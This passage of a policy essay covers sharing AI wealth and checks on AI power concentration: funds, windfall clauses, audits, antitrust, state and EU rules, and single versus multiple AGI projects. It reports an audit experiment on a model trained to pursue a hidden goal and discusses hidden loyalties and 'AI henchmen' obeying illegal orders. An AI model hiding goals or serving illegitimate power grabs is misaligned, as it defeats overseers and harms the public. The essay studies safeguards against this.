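Alaska has protected its Permanent Fund better than the dividend the fund pays to residents. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but the dividend depends on ordinary laws, and legislators set its size each year while also looking for money for schools and roads. The dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but a dollar then bought more than three times as much.

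Norway pays no dividend, so politicians cannot win votes by promising a bigger one. Its 3% spending guideline is flexible, and governments can exceed it in a recession. The guideline has held since 2001 (at 4% until 2017) largely because parties across the spectrum support it. That kind of agreement is hard to copy and rare in Congress.

Even Norway's sovereign wealth fund cannot keep politics out of its investments. It refuses to invest in some companies on ethical grounds. In August 2025 it sold its shares in Caterpillar because Israel used the company's bulldozers in the Palestinian territories, and the US State Department objected. In November Norway's parliament suspended such exclusions while it reviewed the rules, partly because it feared they would force the fund to sell its large holdings in American technology companies.

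Norway's fund faced this pressure even though its rules cap its share of the votes at 10% in almost every company. Norway also keeps the fund's money out of its own economy, where politicians would be most tempted to direct it. Sanders's fund would instead hold half the votes in a few of the most important American companies.

### Promises to give the money away

Companies and their founders could share the gains without being forced to. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extreme profits. They suggest rates that rise with a company's yearly profit, measured against world output:

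| Slice of the company's profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is about $110 trillion, so the rates change at profits of $110 billion, $1.1 trillion and $11 trillion. A company that earned $3.3 trillion would donate 1% of the $990 billion between the first two thresholds and 20% of the $2.2 trillion above the second. That comes to about $450 billion, almost 14% of its profit, or around $55 for each person in the world.

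This schedule raises much less money if several companies share the market. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, four AI companies could together earn $12 trillion in a world economy of $672 trillion. Each would earn $3 trillion, less than 0.5% of world output, and would donate $23 billion. Together the four would give $93 billion, while a single company with the same total profit would give about $1.1 trillion.

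A windfall clause could be legally binding if it were a contract that gave a named party the right to sue to enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law probably allows directors to sign one. Signing costs little today because a windfall is unlikely, but a company that did earn trillions would have a strong reason to escape the promise. It could move profits to an affiliate or press the recipient to renegotiate. No frontier developer has publicly signed a windfall clause.

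OpenAI's history is a warning that a company can weaken its plan to share very large gains before they arrive. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with anything above the limit going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the limits when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26% instead. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under that limit and could receive at most $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the non-profit would get nothing under the old rule and $260 billion under the new one. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the non-profit would get $9 trillion under the old rule and $2.6 trillion under the new one. The change therefore increased the non-profit's share of smaller payouts but greatly reduced its share of very large ones.

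Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which could do a lot of good but gives the public no right to the money. Their shares and options were worth about $140 billion at the offer price, so the pledge covers roughly $112 billion. Split equally, that would be a one-time payment of about $330 to each American, or $14 to each person in the world. A general pledge like this is hard to enforce because it names no recipient who could sue. It becomes binding only when a founder transfers shares to a charity, and even then the founders decide which causes benefit.

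### Countries that own little AI

Most of these plans would pay only people in the country that adopts them. If Sanders's fund paid the whole world, each person would get about $43 a year. That would matter to someone in Burundi, but American voters would give up most of a $1,000 payment.

Countries without AI companies of their own may also have less to share. In Growiec and colleagues' model, the capital income that stays in a country is (1 − ζ)rK, where K is the capital there, r is the return on it and ζ is the fraction that foreigners own. If robots and data centres in a country earn 100 and foreigners own 70% of them, 30 stays. Dividing the domestic owners' capital equally would share out only that 30. Such outflows can be large. One Irish government measure of national income, adjusted mainly for the profits of foreign companies, is more than a third lower than Ireland's GDP.

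AI can reduce a country's income even if the country has no data centres. If a firm in Nairobi replaces clerks who cost $100,000 a year with an American AI service that costs $20,000, the $20,000 goes abroad and the firm keeps the other $80,000. Kenya as a whole gains if the clerks find other work that pays more than $20,000 a year in total, and loses if they can't find any.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, worry that automation will destroy poor countries' main trade advantage, cheap labour. For example, sewing a shirt might cost $1 in Bangladesh and $20 in Germany, with $2 for shipping, so German shops buy from Bangladesh. If a robot in Germany can sew the shirt for $2.50, a Bangladeshi worker has to do it for less than 50 cents to compete. Bangladesh could buy the same robots, but it would still have to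 pay for shipping. Countries such as South Korea and China grew rich partly by starting with this kind of work, and later countries might not be able to follow them.

Poor countries would also gain from cheap AI, for example where there are few doctors or teachers. Robots may replace manual workers later than AI replaces office workers, which would give those countries more time to adapt. But cheaper services do not replace the export income a country needs to pay for imported fuel and machinery.

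### Funds, compute and taxes across borders

A country can get income from foreign AI by buying shares in the companies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, already does this, and it earned 13% in 2024, largely because of American technology companies. Poor countries cannot afford enough shares to do the same. To pay each resident $1,000 a year from a 5% return, a country needs $20,000 of shares per person, and average income in the poorest countries is below about $1,200 a year. These countries would have to receive the shares, or income from them, as a gift or under a treaty.

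Shared compute would let countries run and adapt models themselves. EuroHPC, a joint European body, already pools money from more than 30 countries to build supercomputers and gives researchers and companies time on them. But chips lose their value within a few years, so a single donation of chips would not help for long. Countries that relied on computers abroad could also lose access to them in a political dispute.

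Taxes on AI sales in the customer's country would provide a steadier income and would not depend on donors' goodwill. But they would raise the least money in the poorest countries, because people there can afford the least AI.

International commitments in 2026 have fallen far short of these proposals. The AI summit in New Delhi in February produced only a voluntary declaration in favour of wider access to AI. At the summit, the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global fund of $3 billion to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. Even if governments and companies paid all of it, the fund would equal about 0.3% of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend, mostly on compute.

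Governments have moved partly in the opposite direction on taxes. In January more than 140 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from major parts of the 15% global minimum tax on corporate profits. Countries can still apply a minimum tax to profits those companies report within their borders, but this does little for a country where an AI developer has customers and reports no profit.

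United Nations members are also negotiating a tax treaty that could help such countries, with a protocol on services sold across borders. They plan to finish it in 2027. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, withdrew from the talks in February 2025.

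## Which rules could stop control of AI from gathering in a few hands?

A rule that restrains AI companies usually gives more power to the government that enforces it, while a rule that protects companies from the government leaves them less restrained. If Congress let officials decide which models companies may release, a careful president could use that power to block a dangerous model, but a president who planned to stay in office illegally could use it to block every model that refused to help with the plan.

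It matters whom a proposed rule restrains, who enforces it, and whether the people it restrains could remove it. 80,000 Hours warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove safeguards that became inconvenient. Companies can also drop their own promises, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

### Checks on how companies build AI

Some developers publish the principles they train their models to follow. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that the model should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Publishing the principles lets outsiders complain when a model departs from them. But Anthropic can change both the principles and the model, and the constitution does not cover some of its specialised models. After Grok's unprompted statements about South Africa in 2025, xAI began publishing the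 chatbot's standing instructions. This makes changes to the instructions easier to notice, but it would not reveal a bias that came from training.

Auditors can look for such hidden aims, including hidden loyalties. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The experiment shows that audits can work, though it also suggests that auditors need access to a model's internal workings and training data, which the company controls. A skilled insider might also hide a loyalty better than these researchers hid the goal.

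A company has even more influence over an auditor it chooses and pays. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000 and approved its misleading accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI auditors have no equivalent supervisor.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders. They call agents that would break the law for their masters "AI henchmen". A human henchman may refuse because he fears prison, but a machine has no such fear, so developers would have to build in the refusal. O'Keefe and colleagues think this matters especially for AI that does government work.

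The hardest part is deciding what the law requires. Suppose a president orders an AI system to seize voting machines and attaches a government lawyer's opinion that this is legal. A system that always accepts such opinions offers no protection, while one that relies on its own reading of the law may refuse a valid order. The system could instead wait for a court to rule, which would work for voting machines but would take too long if the order were to stop an incoming missile.

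Law-following AI also needs good laws to work as a safeguard. In a dictatorship, it would enforce whatever laws the dictator enacted. Even in a democracy, someone who could retrain the system could make it stop refusing illegal orders, so its training would need protection from unauthorized changes.

Employees can notice things that auditors miss. In 2024, journalists reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, and OpenAI dropped the condition. State laws now give employees some protection, but differ in who can enforce it. California allows covered employees to sue over retaliation, while Illinois bars private lawsuits and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, according to Wilson Sonsini. A right to sue helps most when the attorney general is friendly with the company. It will help less if AI replaces the employees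 who might have noticed wrongdoing.

Contracts can also prevent one party from making an important decision alone. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence. Reaching that point would change the two companies' rights. A government could similarly require both the defence ministry and an office answerable to parliament to approve changes to what a military model will refuse. But the parties to a contract can usually change it if they all agree, so it protects outsiders only while the parties' interests differ. A requirement set by statute would be harder to undo.

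### Checks on market power

Competition authorities can stop companies from buying important suppliers or rivals. In December 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. The companies abandoned the deal two months later.

A company can gain much of the benefit of a merger without buying its rival. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid for a licence to its models. The British competition authority decided it could review the deal as a merger, then cleared it because it expected little harm to competition. Authorities would have less time for each decision if many developers failed at once, in a bust like the one Wheeler describes.

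Merger control also gives the government leverage over companies. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. If a president controls the authority that approves mergers, a company that wants approval has a reason to do him favours. A company can challenge a blocked merger in court, which limits this danger, but the lawsuit can take so long that the deal fails.

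A stronger measure would bar cloud companies from owning AI models, so that they had no reason to favour their own models over a customer's. The US Congress imposed a similar rule on railways in 1906. Some railways owned coal mines and could charge rival mines more for transport, so Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Three years later, the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned, which left a large gap in the law.

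A similar ban for AI would also have to cover shares, including Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. But Anthropic used those companies' money to become one of Google's strongest competitors. A ban in 2023 might have left the market with fewer frontier developers.

Requiring companies to give competitors or customers access is less drastic than breaking them up. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in search, ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He also banned exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or Gemini. But he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. In the European Union, the Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers move to another provider. Such rules let a company keep businesses that work efficiently together,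 but someone has to keep checking that competitors get usable data and fair terms.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that public research capacity is needed alongside competition policy, because universities without large computers may be unable to test companies' claims about their models. Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, while xAI's main data centre had about 200,000 when Isambard-AI fully opened in July 2025. Researchers can use Isambard-AI to study and test models, but not to build ones as advanced as those of the leading companies.

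Public compute is therefore more useful for testing companies' claims than for limiting their market share. It also depends on its funders. Ministers can cut its budget or refuse time to researchers whose work they dislike. The pilot of America's National AI Research Resource relied partly on contributions from Nvidia and Microsoft, whose products independent researchers may need to criticise.

### The White House accord, Illinois and the European Union

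Three sets of rules introduced since 2025 apply directly to the leading developers. President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the framework is voluntary and creates no new law. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, becoming the first American state to require annual outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

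| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it restrains | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Companies that supply such models in the EU |
| What it requires | Internal controls, an oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | A published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a yearly outside audit | Documentation and a summary of training data; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models |
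| Who enforces it | Nobody | The state's attorney general | The European Commission |
| Largest fine | None | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who could remove it | Each company, for itself | The Illinois legislature or Congress | EU lawmakers |
| Status in December 2026 | Companies have until 31 December to hire an auditor | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits required from 2028 | Rules apply since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |

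The accord's audit rules are weak because each company chooses its own auditor and, as Business Standard notes, there is no single testing method. Two auditors could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and a company could hire the more lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, whose outside audits depend on prerequisites that the proposal does not spell out.

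The companies that signed the AI accord met government officials on 3 December and agreed to put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance by then. If the companies publish what the auditors find, outsiders could learn a lot, even though nobody can fine the companies.

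Board committees may be less independent than they sound. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee its models. Governments can also put pressure on boards. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, and five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the board reinstated him by 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed the directors. Nvidia had also lost about $1 trillion in market value, so the directors may have had other reasons. But a board that reverses a decision under pressure from the president is a doubtful check on cooperation between the company and the government.

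Illinois has a binding law, but its fines are small. Anthropic's recent revenue would cover a $3 million fine in less than half an hour, while the EU's maximum fine for the company would be about $2 billion. Developers may worry more about publicity and lawsuits elsewhere than about the Illinois fines. OpenAI endorsed the law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which suggests that OpenAI does not expect compliance to be very expensive.

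The yearly audits in Illinois check whether a developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety plan. Since the developer writes the plan, it has some influence over the standard that the auditor applies. The plan must also cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so a developer can't avoid scrutiny just by keeping its most dangerous model to itself.

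But Illinois defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, serious injuries and property damage. If executives used AI to take control of a government without hurting anyone, that definition might not cover it. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to fundamental rights or society as a whole. Both sets of rules target companies. The AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where a government's misuse of AI could be most dangerous.

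### Who can remove the state laws?

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois together create a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states. In December 2025, however, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

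Presidents can also stop laws before they pass. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's senate, calling a fellow Republican's AI safety bill "unfixable". The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, and a state House committee had approved it without dissent. It never became law, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports, but its author plans to reintroduce it.

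Only Congress can clearly override the states, and it has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, so her version has better prospects, although Trump could veto it.

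Industry groups argue for one national standard because following 50 different laws is expensive, particularly for small businesses. This objection is reasonable for conflicting state rules on chatbots or age checks, but much weaker for frontier safety laws. Illinois's law, for example, puts its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue.

A federal minimum that states may exceed would be the hardest arrangement for a few people to undo, because a company that won over either Congress or one state would still face the other's rules. Illinois already lets developers comply with its AI law by meeting "equivalent" federal standards, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. This would avoid duplicate work, but it could weaken the law if officials accepted a much looser federal standard as equivalent.

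### Who should get the most dangerous capabilities?

Limiting access to a powerful model makes it harder to misuse, but gives the people who have access an advantage over everyone else. Developers faced this trade-off in 2026 with models that are very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in September.

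The case for limiting access is strong when a few organisations can protect many others. If 10,000 companies use a program with a serious flaw, its maker can use AI to find the flaw and send them all a fix. If everyone got the AI tool at once, criminals could find the flaw and attack companies before they had fixed it. A developer that starts with limited access can widen it later, but it cannot take back a model's parameters after publishing them.

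But a hospital with unusual software gets no help if neither it nor its supplier is on the list. An organisation on the list could also use the model to break into the hospital's computers. The developer has access too, and it chooses who else gets it. If it gives the full model to its own government but not to foreign governments or opposition parties, it may affect who holds political power.

The danger of restricting access depends largely on how long the restriction lasts. Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to eight months, so rivals would probably have similar cyber tools within a year. That delay gives defenders time to repair software without creating a lasting advantage. The danger is greater with a capability that helps its owner stay ahead, such as AI that automates AI research. 80,000 Hours warns that access to the best systems could become very limited if they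 become more dangerous or the market becomes less competitive.

Developers could keep most of the safety benefit of restricting a tool while sharing more of the advantage it gives. They could publish repairs without publishing the tool, and set a date for reviewing each restriction. An independent body could choose who gets access, and include hospitals, rival developers and foreign allies as well as the developer's customers. A government could require this by law, though the body would then need protection from the government too.

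### One AI project or several?

The choice between safety and wide access is sharpest in proposals to combine frontier developers into one project. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI that matches or surpasses people at all cognitive tasks.

A single national project would end the race between American companies, so the project could slow down without losing customers to a domestic rival. The government could protect one project from theft better than five. Peace might also be easier to keep, since two governments with one project each could negotiate limits and inspect each other more easily than a dozen companies could.

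The case against a single national project is that no competitor could expose its mistakes, and citizens and courts would have no independent AI to check its claims. The company and the government would also stop checking each other because they would be partners. This is how Apex AI comes to dominate the government's council in the 80,000 Hours story. A national project might also speed up the international race if China saw it as an attempt to gain a permanent advantage.

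An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose each of five competing projects has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

A single project would have only a 2% risk of an accident, but the people in charge might use it to take power. If a power grab would be as bad as an accident, and the five competitors could prevent each other from taking power, the single project would be safer only if the chance of a power grab were below about 8%.

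These assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Racing might raise each competitor's accident risk to 4%, which would make several projects look much worse. But a permanent dictatorship might be worse than a recoverable accident, which would strengthen the case for several projects. A single project will therefore appeal more to someone who trusts the government's courts and elections than to someone who expects them to fail.

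In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded that a single project would probably do more harm than good. They expected it to concentrate power considerably, and they were unsure whether it would reduce racing or improve security.

### Shared control

Several countries could run one AI project together, so that no single government controlled it. MacAskill and Hadshar suggested in 2025 that such a project could learn from Intelsat, an international organisation set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States initially had about 61% of the votes, which let it lead and gave it a reason to join, but it could not make important decisions without the support of other members holding at least 12.5% of the votes.

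An AI project could use similar rules and require a larger majority for the most dangerous decisions, such as allowing military use or changing what the model refuses to do. But votes would offer little protection if all the data centres were in one country. If they were in Nevada, for example, the American government could send soldiers to seize them regardless of the vote. The members could spread the data centres across several countries, or divide the model so that no country could run it alone. Either measure would make the project slower and more expensive.

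The other approach is to keep several competing projects under common limits. All the companies would admit the same inspectors and stop at the same danger signs. This would reduce the pressure to race while leaving rivals able to expose each other. The limits could conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A legislature could allow safety agreements but require an independent authority to approve them, so that companies could not use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or shut out new rivals.

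Shared limits are probably a better starting point than a merged project because they are easier to reverse. If the inspectors are corrupt or incompetent, governments can replace them, and the separate developers will still exist. Breaking up a single project would be much harder once its leaders controlled the best AI. But shared limits can also fail if one country or company secretly breaks them and gains a large lead. Governments and companies have more reason to accept inspections while none of them is sure of winning.
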